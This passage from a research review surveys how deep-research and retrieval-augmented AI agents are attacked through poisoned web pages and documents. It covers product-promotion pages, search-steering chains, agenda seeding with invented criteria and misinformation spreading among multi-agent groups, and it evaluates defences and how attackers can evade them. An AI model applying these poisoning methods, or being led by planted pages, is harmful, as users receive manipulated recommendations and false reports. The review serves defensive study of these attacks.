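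Altering more pages made the attack more effective. When the researchers altered the three most frequent pages instead of one, the share of all OmniThink reports that named the product rose from 22% to 33%. When they altered every retrieved page from one Reddit community, STORM encountered the text in 90% of runs and named the product in 51% of reports.

Burying the text in a long page gave limited protection. In another test, the agents received complete Reddit threads with about 130 words added at the end. The added words made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved, but 30% to 53% of the reports written after exposure named the product.

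All three systems wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model might be less likely to accept a poisoned page's claims. How often the same pages recur is less likely to have changed, since that depends heavily on the search engine. The researchers also picked their target pages by watching the agents' searches. A real attacker would have to guess the pages from ordinary search results or run the open systems first.

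### Supplement advice and the cost of the defences

After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of online communities about medical supplements reported that people were already attempting such attacks there. The researchers therefore also tested whether they could make Co-STORM recommend a compound that doesn't exist. They used 460 questions based on real posts in these communities, such as whether to take a certain compound.

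The altered text reached the agent for 99 of the 460 questions (21.5%), and the invented compound appeared in 46 reports (10%). Exposure was much lower than in the main test, probably because the questions were more varied. But when the agent was exposed to the altered text, it named the compound 46% of the time, nearly as often as it named invented products in the main test.

The simplest defence is to block user-generated pages. This stops attacks through those platforms, but an attacker could still tamper with other sites. Blocking all eight platforms reduced the number of pages Co-STORM retrieved per question from 12.5 to 10.2, because the system didn't search for replacements. The reports' average score, graded by a model, fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of how much the sources differed fell from 0.604 to 0.585. Zhang and colleagues conclude that blocking degrades the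 reports, but the measured loss is tiny. They argue that the scores mostly reflect how well the model writes and don't measure the value of first-hand experience. That is plausible, especially for questions about restaurants or cancelling a contract, but the experiment doesn't show it.

Automatic detection performed poorly. The researchers tried three detectors that measure how predictable a text is to a language model, since some older attacks produce garbled text. The detectors scored between 0.62 and 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The altered snippets were more predictable than the genuine ones, so a filter for strange text would have discarded real users' comments and kept the advertisement.

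Comparing finished reports didn't expose the attack either. A poisoned report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on different questions in the topic were to each other. A stricter test would use two clean runs of the same question as the baseline. However, an operator wouldn't normally have a clean report to compare with. The researchers calculated that having a language model screen every retrieved page would increase the number of model calls by 33% to 61%, but they didn't test whether the screening would catch the attack.

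### How an early page steers later searches

What an agent reads affects what it looks for next, so its searches can narrow even without an attack. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of web-browsing agents on Korean topics, describes runs in which the agent settles on a candidate answer early, then searches only within material about that candidate and treats conditions it hasn't checked as satisfied. *Harness-Search* (2026) compared the wording of successive searches and found that several agents increasingly returned to terms like those in their first query.

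An attacker can get the agent to ask a question that the attacker's other pages answer. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT Researcher, an open system that reads a first batch of documents, divides the user's question into subquestions, and searches again for each one. In one example, the user asks about the state of commercial nuclear fusion. The attacker's documents falsely claim that the mainstream magnetic approach has failed and that "sonofusion" is taking over. After reading some of them, the agent adds a subquestion about sonofusion. Searching for it returns more of the attacker's documents, which seem to confirm the first ones. In this run, 77% of the subquestions and 86% of the retrieved documents were contaminated.

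The attack used up to five documents per question, each presenting one step of an argument and citing the others as earlier findings. To measure contamination, the researchers extracted 30 claims from each report and had a language model judge which ones matched the false documents. Claims about causes or the overall framing of a topic counted for more than simple facts. With five documents, the weighted share of contaminated claims averaged 26.4% across 25 questions. It was 35.1% for questions about future trends and 14.2% for comparisons of methods, perhaps because a comparison gives the agent a fixed structure to follow.

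Pan and colleagues then separated the effect of the agent's plan from the effect of the documents it retrieved later. They saved the lists of subquestions from runs with one and with five false documents, and reran the searches for each list with either one or five false documents available.

| List of subquestions | One false document available | Five false documents available |
|---|---|---|
| From runs with one false document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
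| From runs with five false documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the first list, four extra false documents made no difference. The list from the more heavily poisoned runs raised contamination even when only one false document was available. The bottom-right cell repeats the conditions of the main experiment, which gave 26.4%, so differences of about three points may be noise, but changing the list had a larger effect than that.

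More rounds of research didn't remove the false claims. With three false documents, contamination stayed between 13% and 16% at all four research depths tested, but its form changed. In short investigations, the system tended to adopt the attacker's overall framing. In longer ones, it repeated more of the false material as plain fact, which a reader may find harder to spot.

The researchers gave the attacker an advantage in the simulation by adding the false documents to the candidate results for every subquestion. The documents still had to outrank real web pages to reach the agent, but on the live web a page must first appear in the search engine's results. The attack was also weaker on two other open systems, with average contamination of 15.9% on DeerFlow and 7.5% on Perplexica, compared with 38.5% on GPT Researcher for the same ten questions.

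These results are compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding that agents adopted early falsehoods less often than late ones. Zhu and colleagues inserted their documents at a single point in the investigation, so a search prompted by an early document couldn't find more of them. In *Breadcrumbing*, Luo and colleagues found that follow-up searches often diluted a single planted page, but an attacker who could add one coordinated entry to the results of every search succeeded much more often. *EcoGEO* (2026) likewise found that a coordinated set of pages promoted a product more effectively than optimising separate pages in the same way. An early falsehood is therefore most dangerous when the attacker has also supplied the pages that the agent will look for next.

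### Changing the criterion instead of the answer

In November 2026, Luo and colleagues tested what they call agenda seeding, an attack of this kind that makes no false claim about which product is best. The attacker invents a criterion for comparing products, presents it as important in a normal-looking buying guide, and publishes other pages on which the attacker's product scores well by that criterion. For portable power stations, the invented criterion was an index of stability under changing loads. The buying guide never mentioned the attacker's product and otherwise matched the honest reviews.

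The experiment used 20 product categories, each with five invented brands. In each category, one brand was clearly the best on the ordinary criteria, and the attacker promoted the brand in third place. Each category had 18 honest pages, or 6 in a version meant to represent an obscure subject. An agent searched in three rounds, wrote a report and ranked the products. The full experiment, including runs with defences, comprised 3,520 runs in a closed test environment. The table covers the runs without defences, with 100 runs in each cell, and every attack used three pages.

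| Attack | Attacker's product ranked first, 18 honest pages | Attacker's product ranked first, 6 honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Pages that call the product the best | 0% | 6% |
| The same pages with an instruction to AI systems | 5% | 1% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 28% |

The second row is good evidence that honest sources can outweigh false ones. The agents read the promotional pages in every run and cited them in at least 99% of runs, but they nearly always sided with the honest majority. That majority was unusually clear because the researchers generated all the honest pages from the same table of scores.

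Honest pages could not outvote the attacker in agenda seeding. None of them mentioned the invented criterion, so none contradicted the claim that it mattered or the scores that the attacker reported. The criterion appeared in at least 96% of the reports. The share of runs in which the best product came first fell from 100% to 80% with 18 honest pages and to 64% with 6.

The agents often helped the attacker by searching for the criterion themselves, in 72% of runs with 18 honest pages and 88% with 6. But the attacker didn't always need to steer the search, because with 6 honest pages, 82% of runs found the attacker's pages about the criterion in the first round. Luo and colleagues also ran two of the three models with a single round of searching. The attacker's product then came first in 6.2% of runs (5 of 80), compared with 12.5% (10 of 80) for three rounds. With so few cases, the apparent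 harm from extra searching could be due to chance.

With 6 honest pages, Qwen3.8-Flash put the attacker's product first in 47.5% of runs, Kimi K3 in 30% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 7.5%. DeepSeek's reports all mentioned the invented criterion, but it rarely decided the ranking. Keeping a dubious criterion from deciding the ranking may be the most useful skill here, since an agent can't avoid reading about such criteria.

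Agenda seeding contains no instructions to AI systems, so defences that look for them miss it. A detector that removed every page containing such an instruction left the attack's success rate at 20% (an average for Qwen and DeepSeek over both versions). Telling the agents to cross-check sources and distrust poorly supported criteria cut the rate to 8.8%. However, when there was no attack, the same advice reduced correct recommendations from 100% to 86%, mostly because the agents declined to name a winner. Labelling pages that the agent had found by following up a single site's idea cut the success rate to 15% without this drop in correct recommendations.

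The two studies had different results on whether keeping the agent close to the user's original question helps. Pan and colleagues added the original question to the prompt whenever GPT Researcher proposed new subquestions. This cut contamination from 38.5% to 18.3% on ten questions and raised a measure of report quality from 0.50 to 0.62. Luo and colleagues discarded follow-up searches whose wording was too far from the original question, which had no effect on agenda seeding's success. Their filter removed only 39% of the searches for the invented criterion, along with 9% of normal searches. Both results may hold because the methods differ. Also, a search about sonofusion strays from a question about commercial fusion, while a search about how stable a power station is looks like sensible research.

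### When further searching corrects an answer

The best evidence for repeated searching comes from Bi and colleagues, who compared it with a single search over the same pages. In the single-search version, the model received the full text of the top results and had to answer. In the other, it could search repeatedly and choose which pages to open. They tested Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, each with an ordinary prompt and with a warning about manipulation. In all four combinations, the model recommended the invented brands less often when it could keep searching. The benefit remained when the researchers counted only questions on which both versions had seen the poisoned content, so avoiding bad pages doesn't fully explain it.

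The searching agents weren't much better at explaining what was wrong with the false evidence, though. They may have found more genuine products to recommend, which would push out an invented brand without anyone noticing it was fake. That would help less on a factual question with only one answer.

Agents often seem to drop a false claim when they check it against outside evidence. Across all ten agents, with the warning prompt, Bi and colleagues identified 23 runs in which an agent accepted an invented brand and then opened new evidence about it from outside the attack. The agent dropped the brand in 17 of those runs. The sample is small, and the researchers could count only runs in which the agent's intermediate text showed that it had accepted the brand. Still, the main problem appears to be that agents rarely look for outside evidence after accepting a claim.

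Forcing an agent to keep searching can recover missing evidence, but usually doesn't. *Harness-Search* includes an auditor that rejects incomplete summaries and sends the system back to search. In 1,667 cases where documents needed for the answer were still missing, the new searches found at least one of them 347 times, or about one time in five. That test had no attacker, and with one, the extra searches could also return more poisoned documents.

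### Several agents answering together

An operator can also run several agents and let them discuss the answer, instead of making one agent search longer. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when some agents in such a group have read something false but none tries to deceive the others. The study used three open models, and all agents in a group ran the same model. Their tasks were choosing the word that fits a sentence, judging whether an action is ethical, and answering factual questions that take several steps.

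A single agent's accuracy fell by 12 to 43 percentage points when it read a false passage relevant to the question. Irrelevant passages usually lowered it by at most 6 points. The group experiments used only passages that two other models had confirmed as misleading, so their results apply to unusually effective misinformation.

Groups of three agents discussed each question for up to five turns, with none, one, two or all three having read the false passage. They settled the answer either by anonymous vote or by what the researchers call consensus, which means taking the final answer of the last agent to speak. The researchers compared each group with a majority vote among three agents that never communicated, with the same number misled. Without this comparison, a group could look resistant to misinformation simply because most of its members hadn't read any.

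When one agent in three had read the poisoned passage, discussion was never significantly better than the plain vote. On the ethical questions, discussion followed by a vote was 7 to 12 points worse in all three models. The misled agent sometimes persuaded another agent that would otherwise have voted against it. Discussion also used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for the plain vote.

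When two or all three agents had read the passage, most of the answers counted in the plain vote were misled. In two of the models, discussion then improved accuracy by up to 24 points with voting and up to 29 with consensus. The third, Llama 3.3, benefited on only some tasks. Groups in which every agent had read the passage still scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that hadn't. When no agent had read it, adding agents and letting them talk each changed accuracy by at most 4 points. So a group helps mainly when some of its members might be misled and others aren't.

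Whether voting or consensus works better also depends on how many agents are misled. When one of three agents was misled, voting beat consensus on the ethical questions by 6 to 13 points. When all three were misled, consensus was at least about as accurate as voting and sometimes 9 points better. In a test with five agents on the sentence task, accuracy fell from 75–87% when none had read the false passage to 37–58% when all had. Consensus did as well as voting or better at nearly every number in between, although for one model this was largely because some votes were unreadable and counted as lost.

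When agents decide by consensus, the last speaker has a lot of influence. Groups adopted a lone misled agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when that agent spoke last and in at most 17% when it spoke first. Apart from this effect, misled agents weren't especially persuasive, but they disagreed with the other agents more often and so had more chances to change another agent's answer. A lead agent that writes a report from its subagents' notes is in a similar position to the last speaker, so what it reads itself probably matters more than what any one subagent reads.

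A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points with voting and 28 with consensus when all three agents had read the false passage. It did not measurably reduce accuracy when the passage was true. Adding a fourth agent to list unsupported claims just before the vote never improved accuracy, perhaps because the others had already stated their answers.

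Becker and colleagues chose which agents would read the false passage, but in a real system the searches determine this. Voting gives no protection if all the agents rely on the same recurring page, just as with sources that share an origin. It also helps less when the error is common. Co-STORM named the invented product in 31% of its reports. Suppose an operator ran it three times per question and kept only the recommendations that appeared in at least two reports. The invented product would remain about 22% of the time if the runs failed independently, and 31% if the same questions failed in every run.

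## Whether the method of combining sources can limit the damage

A vote among several agents fails when they have all read the same poisoned page. A vote among the records avoids that problem, because an attacker who controls one record gets only one vote. Concatenation doesn't produce separate votes. In 2024, Xiang and colleagues introduced an alternative called RobustRAG, which works in three steps:

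1. The system divides the retrieved records into groups that don't overlap. By default, each group holds a single record.
2. The model answers the question from each group alone, or replies "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant.
3. The system combines the answers under a rule that limits how much any one group can contribute.

A poisoned record can change the answer only for its own group. Combining the answers is the hard part, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" give the same answer but don't match word for word. RobustRAG's two versions handle this differently.

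### Counting keywords

The first version extracts keywords from each answer. These are informative words, such as names, nouns and numbers, and short phrases made of them. It counts each keyword once per answer, so a record that repeats "Cook" fifty times adds only one to the count. It then drops the keywords that appear in too few answers and gives the rest to the model in alphabetical order. The model writes the final answer from these keywords without seeing the records again.

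The method keeps a keyword if its count reaches a threshold, the smaller of α × n and β. The operator chooses α and β, and n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". With α = 0.3 and β = 3, ten such answers give a threshold of three.

Suppose the system retrieves ten records for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and answers the question from each one separately. Six of the answers contain "Altman", and the other four are vaguer. An attacker then plants a record that names Tim Cook, and it replaces one of the honest records.

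| Keyword | Count before the attack | Count after the attack | Reaches the threshold of three? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 6 | 5 or 6 | Yes |
| Cook | 0 | at most 1 | No |

The final prompt includes "Altman" and leaves out "Cook" no matter what the planted record contains. The attacker would need three planted records to get "Cook" past the threshold, and at least four to push "Altman" below it.

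An attacker can more easily promote a false name that already appears in honest records. If two honest records give an outdated name, one planted record can raise its count to three.

The protection also weakens when few records produce an answer, because the threshold falls with n. With α = 0.2, the value Xiang and colleagues used in their main tests, a single mention is enough when n is five or less, so "Cook" would reach the final prompt. The lower threshold keeps the system from discarding every keyword on a poorly covered question, but those are also the questions on which reliable sources are least likely to outnumber a false one.

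### Adding up next-word probabilities

Extracting keywords loses too much information when the answer is a paragraph or longer, so the second version combines the groups while the model is writing. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability between 0 and 1. At each step, RobustRAG gets these probabilities separately for each group, adds them up, and chooses the token with the highest total.

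One record can add at most 1 to any total. If nine honest records give "Sam" a total of 7.1 and the runner-up 0.8, a poisoned record can reduce the gap from 6.3 to no less than 5.3. When the gap is small in a long answer, the system can instead use the token the model would choose without any records, which the attacker can't alter.

This version needs the model's probabilities at every step. Xiang and colleagues didn't run it on GPT-3.5, because it would have required too many calls to OpenAI's service.

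### What the certificate proves

Testing a defence against known attacks does not show whether a better attack would succeed. Certified robustness is a proof, possible for some questions, that the answer stays correct whatever an attacker writes in a limited number of records. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the question, the model and the defence.

For the keyword version, a program first counts the keywords from the honest records. With a threshold of three and one poisoned record, keywords with an honest count of three or more always survive and those with a count of zero or one never do, so the attacker can decide only whether keywords with a count of two survive. The program generates the final answer for every possible combination of these undecided keywords and certifies the question if all the answers are correct. It also allows for a poisoned record that produces "I don't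 know", which can change the threshold. If more than 15 keywords are undecided, there are too many combinations to check, and the question counts as uncertified.

This procedure requires the honest records and the correct answer, so it can be used to evaluate a defence on test questions but not to check whether a particular live answer is safe.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions from each of several collections. Google Search supplied ten passages per question, and the attacker controlled one of them. The table shows the results for short answers on RealtimeQA, a collection of questions about current events. Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which the answer is provably correct. The attack success figures are for attacks that plant false statements.

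| Model and method | Correct, no attack | Certified accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, concatenation | 69% | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B, keywords | 71% | 38% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B, next-word probabilities | 62% | 37% | 11% |
| Llama-2-7B, concatenation | 61% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama-2-7B, keywords | 64% | 34% | 11% |
| Llama-2-7B, next-word probabilities | 61% | 31% | 3% |

The poisoned passage reached the model every time, so the last column is also the adoption rate. By the n × a rule, ten sources combined by concatenation would carry about eight times the risk of one source, compared with 1.1 to 1.5 times when combined using keywords and 0.3 to 1.1 times using next-word probabilities.

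Certified accuracy is much lower than accuracy under the attacks tested. Mistral with keywords still answered 72% of questions correctly when the attacker planted a false statement, but only 38% were certified. Accuracy against the best possible attack lies between the two. Certification is easier when the possible answers are fixed in advance and the system can count votes. On a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, Mistral answered 81% of questions correctly without an attack, and 71% were certified.

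Xiang and colleagues also varied the number of passages from 2 to 20. Both ordinary and certified accuracy rose as they added passages, although the gains were small beyond ten. With this method of combining passages, adding more made the answers safer, as long as the attacker still controlled only one.

### When separate reading fails

The honest records that answer the question have to outnumber the poisoned ones. When the attacker controlled five of the ten passages, certified accuracy fell to zero.

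Questions that require facts from several records are a more basic problem. In the supplier task from *DRNOISE*, no true record identifies the right supplier on its own, so the model would probably answer "I don't know" when it reads each one separately. The false trade review names a supplier outright, so the answer drawn from it could be the only one left to count. Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking such questions into simpler ones and applying RobustRAG to each, but they didn't test this.

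Later results are consistent with this weakness. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) compares the keyword version with a filter that uses the model's attention, a measure of how strongly each passage affects the output. The keyword version had the lower attack success rate in 23 of 30 comparisons, with an average of about 4%. But the attention filter did better in all six tests on HotpotQA, where questions usually combine facts from two documents.

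Copies of a poisoned source can get past RobustRAG because it limits the influence of each group, not each origin. If three of the ten records reprint one poisoned news-agency story, "Cook" gets three votes and passes the threshold. A certificate for one poisoned record doesn't cover this case. Even a single document can end up in two groups if the system splits it into overlapping chunks. An operator could group records by website or origin, but would first have to know which records belong together.

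An attacker who can edit an existing page can remove the most useful honest record, whereas a newly planted record displaces only the lowest-ranked one. Allowing for edits lowered Mistral's certified accuracy on RealtimeQA from 38% to 28% with keywords, and from 37% to 23% with next-word probabilities.

The keyword and next-word versions lower the quality of long answers even without an attack. Xiang and colleagues had another model score short biographies from 0 to 100. Mistral's biographies scored 78.4 with concatenation, 64.8 with keywords and 71.2 with the better-scoring setting of the next-word version. Larger groups of sources give the model more context for each answer but leave fewer votes. On RealtimeQA, groups of three removed the seven-point loss in Mistral's next-word version but lowered certified accuracy.

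### The cost of reading records separately

When it reads ten records one at a time, the keyword version needs eleven model calls instead of one. Response times were only 1.2 to 3.7 times those of concatenation in Xiang and colleagues' measurements, because each call reads only one record and the calls can run in parallel.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found it slower in their own set-up. In *PRA-RAG*, they measured about 26 to 27 seconds per question for the keyword version, compared with about 7 seconds for another defence on the same questions. That may be too slow for an assistant that has to respond immediately, but it might be acceptable for a research agent that already works for several minutes.

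### Other tests of RobustRAG

Attack success rates against RobustRAG vary widely between studies. Tan and colleagues measured 7% to 24% with one poisoned text among eight. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) reports that a newer attack, also using one document per question, succeeded against a defence modelled on RobustRAG on 43% of attempts for Natural Questions, 39% for HotpotQA and 20% for MS-MARCO. This test reused the documents from the test without a defence, so an attack tailored to RobustRAG could succeed more often.

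These results don't contradict the certificate, because it covered only about a third of the short-answer questions in the original tests. An attacker could still succeed on the rest, but the earlier attacks were too weak to do so on most of them.

The highest rates, 73% to 80%, come from *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), which presents a rival defence called RAGDefender. Its tests used PoisonedRAG, which normally plants several texts per question, so the planted texts may well have outnumbered the honest ones, a situation RobustRAG isn't designed for. In another of the paper's tests, the attacker knew how RAGDefender works and tried to evade it. Attack success was as low as 5% against RAGDefender, compared with 76% against RobustRAG. However, RAGDefender's developers ran this test themselves and may not have found the best way to evade it.

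### Keeping the largest group of records that agree

RobustRAG's final answer loses detail because the model never reads the records together. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses separate reading only to decide which records to trust. The model first answers from each record alone. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and a program finds the largest set of records whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, the program picks the one with higher-ranked records. The main model then reads the chosen records in full and writes the answer.

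The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, the lowest-ranked of which was poisoned with an injected instruction. Biographies are again scored out of 100.

| Method | RealtimeQA, no attack | RealtimeQA, attacked | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 77% | 64% | 81 | 10 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71% | 70% | 61 | 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 76% | 80 | 79 |

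ReliabilityRAG kept nearly all the quality of concatenation and nearly all the protection of RobustRAG. Shen and colleagues report similar results for planted false statements.

The guarantee is weaker, though, because it assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and that the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes. Under those conditions, the chance of choosing only honest documents approaches 100% as the number of documents grows. The checker was about 91% accurate on ordinary examples but only 70% on deliberately difficult ones.

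Checking for contradictions can also miss false claims. A false claim that no legitimate page mentions, such as an invented software feature, may not contradict any of them. The poisoned record could then end up in the chosen set, and the model would read it in full alongside the others.

### PRA-RAG and its geometric bound

PRA-RAG, by Tan and colleagues, compares the texts as lists of numbers, so the model doesn't have to answer separately from each one. In its standard set-up, it retrieves eight texts and forms all 56 possible combinations of three. An encoder turns each combination into a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together. The program then looks for the combination at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the points. It averages the numerical representations of that combination's three texts, giving more weight to those closest to the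 question, and the model answers from the average.

The method relies on clean combinations, those without a poisoned text, forming the majority and lying close together. With one poisoned text among eight, 35 of the 56 combinations of three are clean, or 63%. With two, only 20 are clean, or 36%, and the proof no longer applies. A simple vote among the eight texts could tolerate three poisoned ones, so voting by combination gives up much of the theoretical protection.

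The proof shows that if a ball of radius R still contains a majority of the points after any permitted attack, an attack can move the point that the program selects by at most 2R. The practical version of the algorithm uses an approximation, which raises the limit to 3R.

This bound applies to the numerical representation and doesn't guarantee a correct answer. It is also loose. Tan and colleagues measure distance as an angle, and the average bound for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions under PoisonedRAG was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, while two representations with no measured similarity are 90 degrees apart. The proof guarantees that the selected texts are clean only if the clean and poisoned combinations lie in separate regions, which Tan and colleagues have to assume.

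In practice, PRA-RAG blocked the attacks much better than the bound suggests. The table gives results for Mistral-7B under PoisonedRAG, with one planted text among eight.

| Method | Natural Questions, correct | Natural Questions, attack success | HotpotQA, correct | HotpotQA, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 26% | 46% | 17% | 48% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 66% | 9% | 56% | 24% |
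| PRA-RAG | 62% | 1% | 37% | 3% |

PRA-RAG had the lowest attack success rate, but RobustRAG gave more correct answers, especially on HotpotQA. A method with a low attack success rate can therefore still give many wrong answers or refusals. With another model, Vicuna-7B, PRA-RAG was better on both measures.

PRA-RAG also did well in conditions its proof does not cover. In one test, four of 20 texts were poisoned and each combination had five texts, so only 28% of the combinations had no poisoned text. Attacks still succeeded at most 2% of the time, probably because the planted texts differed noticeably from honest ones. An attacker who knew about the defence would try to make that difference smaller. Tan and colleagues tested four existing attacks but none designed to defeat PRA-RAG.

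The method took about 6 seconds per question with eight texts. With 16 texts, there are 560 combinations, and the time rose to over a minute. The researchers then used a random sample of 200 combinations, which reduced the time to about 12 seconds.

### Measuring disagreement with EvidentialRAG

The methods above choose which evidence to use and then answer. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) adds the option of telling the user that the sources disagree. A small model reads each of five records and scores how strongly that record supports each candidate answer. The system converts these scores into shares of belief, leaving part of the total unassigned to represent uncertainty.

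Suppose there are two candidate answers, Altman and Cook, and one record supports Altman with a score of 8. The system divides the score by itself plus the number of candidates, so Altman gets 8/10, or 0.8, and 0.2 remains unassigned. A second record gives the same shares to Cook. The system multiplies the shares to see how far the records conflict, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. It moves 60% of this conflict into uncertainty and adds the part that both records left unassigned:

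0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.64 ≈ 0.42

The system answers directly if uncertainty is below 0.35 and declines to answer if it is 0.65 or more. In between, as here, it reports the disagreement.

With more than two records, the system adds them one at a time, and the order can matter a great deal. Applying the formulas to four records for Altman and one for Cook, all with a score of 8, gives these results:

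| Order of the records | Final uncertainty | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cook first, then four for Altman | 0.02 | Answers "Altman" |
| Four for Altman, then Cook | 0.48 | Reports a disagreement |

One poisoned record could therefore make a settled question look disputed, depending on where it appears in the list. The formulas treat both answers alike, so four planted records and one honest record listed first would produce the answer "Cook" with high confidence. They also treat every record as separate evidence, so copies of a false claim reinforce each other.

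Hossain and colleagues tested EvidentialRAG on questions with ambiguous or contradictory evidence from CRAG, a standard test of RAG systems. With concatenation, 68.4% of responses contained an unsupported or contradicted claim, compared with 45.3% for the best existing method they tried and 34.8% for EvidentialRAG. EvidentialRAG properly described the disagreement in 51.2% of conflicts, compared with 12.1% for concatenation. It took 1.7 times as long as concatenation, and on ordinary questions it was about as accurate as the best existing method.

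Nobody had planted the conflicting evidence to deceive the system, and Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the model scoring the records may behave differently when someone does.

### Filtering by meaning and conflict

Another approach is to remove suspicious documents before the model answers. The first of two filtering stages in *SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies two tests. One looks for documents that are unusually similar to each other, since texts planted for the same question often share phrasing. In the other, a language model maps the people, things and relationships in each document and compares the result with ten documents that the researchers had checked by hand. The system removes a document only if both tests flag it, to avoid discarding legitimate ones.

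In the second stage, the model checks each retrieved document against the question, the other documents and its own knowledge. It ignores information it judges to be poisoned, contradictory or irrelevant.

With GPT-4o and 20% of the texts poisoned, SeCon-RAG cut the attack's success rate from 30.5% to 5.5% on HotpotQA, from 31.8% to 1.0% on Natural Questions, and from 16.4% to 3.6% on MS-MARCO. In the hardest setting, which Si and colleagues call 100% poisoning, GPT-4o with SeCon-RAG answered 83.6% of HotpotQA questions correctly, and the attack succeeded on 2.4%.

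The second stage seems to block more attacks than the first. In tests with a Mistral model on HotpotQA at 100% poisoning, attack success was 8% with both stages, 25% without the first and 56% without the second. A single planted document has no near-copies to cluster with, so the first stage would often let it through.

Relying on what the model already knows works well for the established facts in these collections but is much less useful for recent events, private documents or obscure products. The extra checks also take time. On Natural Questions at 100% poisoning, SeCon-RAG took 1.06 minutes per batch, compared with 0.67 for a simpler filter.

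### Deep-research agents

These methods were built for systems that search once and give a short answer. Luo and colleagues point out in their survey that the guarantees cover a single round of retrieval and assume that most of the results are honest. The defences tested on research agents are mainly instructions to verify claims, like the warning prompt that Bi and colleagues used.

The certificate doesn't carry over to agents because it holds only if an attack leaves the other records unchanged. A poisoned page can change an agent's next search, as in the fusion example from Pan and colleagues, and so change which honest pages the agent finds. If most of that search's results come from the attacker, a vote among them favours the attacker's claim.

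Even if later searches were unaffected, a long report would be hard to certify. If a report depended on ten answers, each with an independent 71% chance of being certified (the best rate in RobustRAG's main tests), all ten would be certified only about 3% of the time. An operator could still have the agent read each page separately within a search, which should make it harder for one page to dominate that step. But much of a research agent's work is connecting facts from different pages, which is harder when it reads them separately.

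## Whether provenance and citations make contamination visible

Provenance is the recorded history of where content came from and how it reached an AI system. It might let the system recognise a poisoned record without needing other sources to outvote it. The system can use this history to decide how much weight to give a record, and investigators can use it to trace a wrong answer to its cause. Readers use a small part of it when they check a citation.

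### Weighting records by type of source

The potential benefit is largest when some sources are much easier to poison than others. In the earlier example, adding an open forum to four well-guarded sources raised the chance of exposure from 3.9% to 33%. A system that identified and ignored the forum would reduce the chance to 3.9% again.

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) tests a milder version that ranks weak sources lower. The retriever collects the 15 documents most similar to the question. The system then multiplies each document's similarity score by a fixed weight for its source type and keeps the top five.

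| Type of source | Weight |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

Suppose a forum post has a similarity score of 0.80 and a government page has 0.60. The forum post ranks first on similarity alone, but the weighted scores are 0.32 and 0.54, so the government page ranks first after weighting.

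The test used 120 health documents and ten questions on subjects such as vaccine safety. Ten of the documents contained misleading medical claims, all labelled "user-generated" or "AI-generated". Weighting raised the share of relevant documents among the top five from 48% to 72%, but lowered the share of misleading ones only from 32% to 28%. The misleading share fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two, apparently because the weights also pushed down honest blogs and forum posts that had been competing with the misleading documents.

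All ten questions still had at least one misleading document among their five, so exposure didn't fall. The test is too small to predict how a real system would behave, but its conditions favoured the defence because every misleading document had an accurate label.

### A trust score that includes provenance

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, combined provenance with other signals. Their system screens documents before they enter the database, scores the retrieved ones for trust, and then has three different models answer from those that remain. The trust score is

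trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × agreement + 0.20 × relevance

The provenance score is 1.0 for an approved source, 0.5 for an unknown one and 0.1 for one tagged as poisoned. Agreement measures how much of a document's wording also appears in the other retrieved documents. Relevance gets the smallest weight because attackers write their texts to look relevant. The system drops any document whose combined score is below 0.35.

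The table shows the formula's results for an honest document and for one planted document under three different labels. The agreement and relevance values are invented for illustration.

| Document | Provenance | Agreement | Relevance | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, unknown source | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| Planted, tagged as poisoned | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.42 |
| Planted, unknown source | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
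| Planted, approved source | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.82 |

Adding the tag moves the planted document from above the honest one to below it in the ranking, but the planted document still gets into the prompt.

Against the original PoisonedRAG documents, the whole system cut attack success from 79% to 1% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 10% on HotpotQA. The trust score contributed little to this reduction. The initial screening blocked the planted documents on 99 of 100 Natural Questions items by detecting a single feature of their formatting. When the researchers changed the formatting but kept the false text, every planted document got through. Attack success on Natural Questions was then 62% with the defences and 56% without them, and on HotpotQA it was 85% with them and 86% without.

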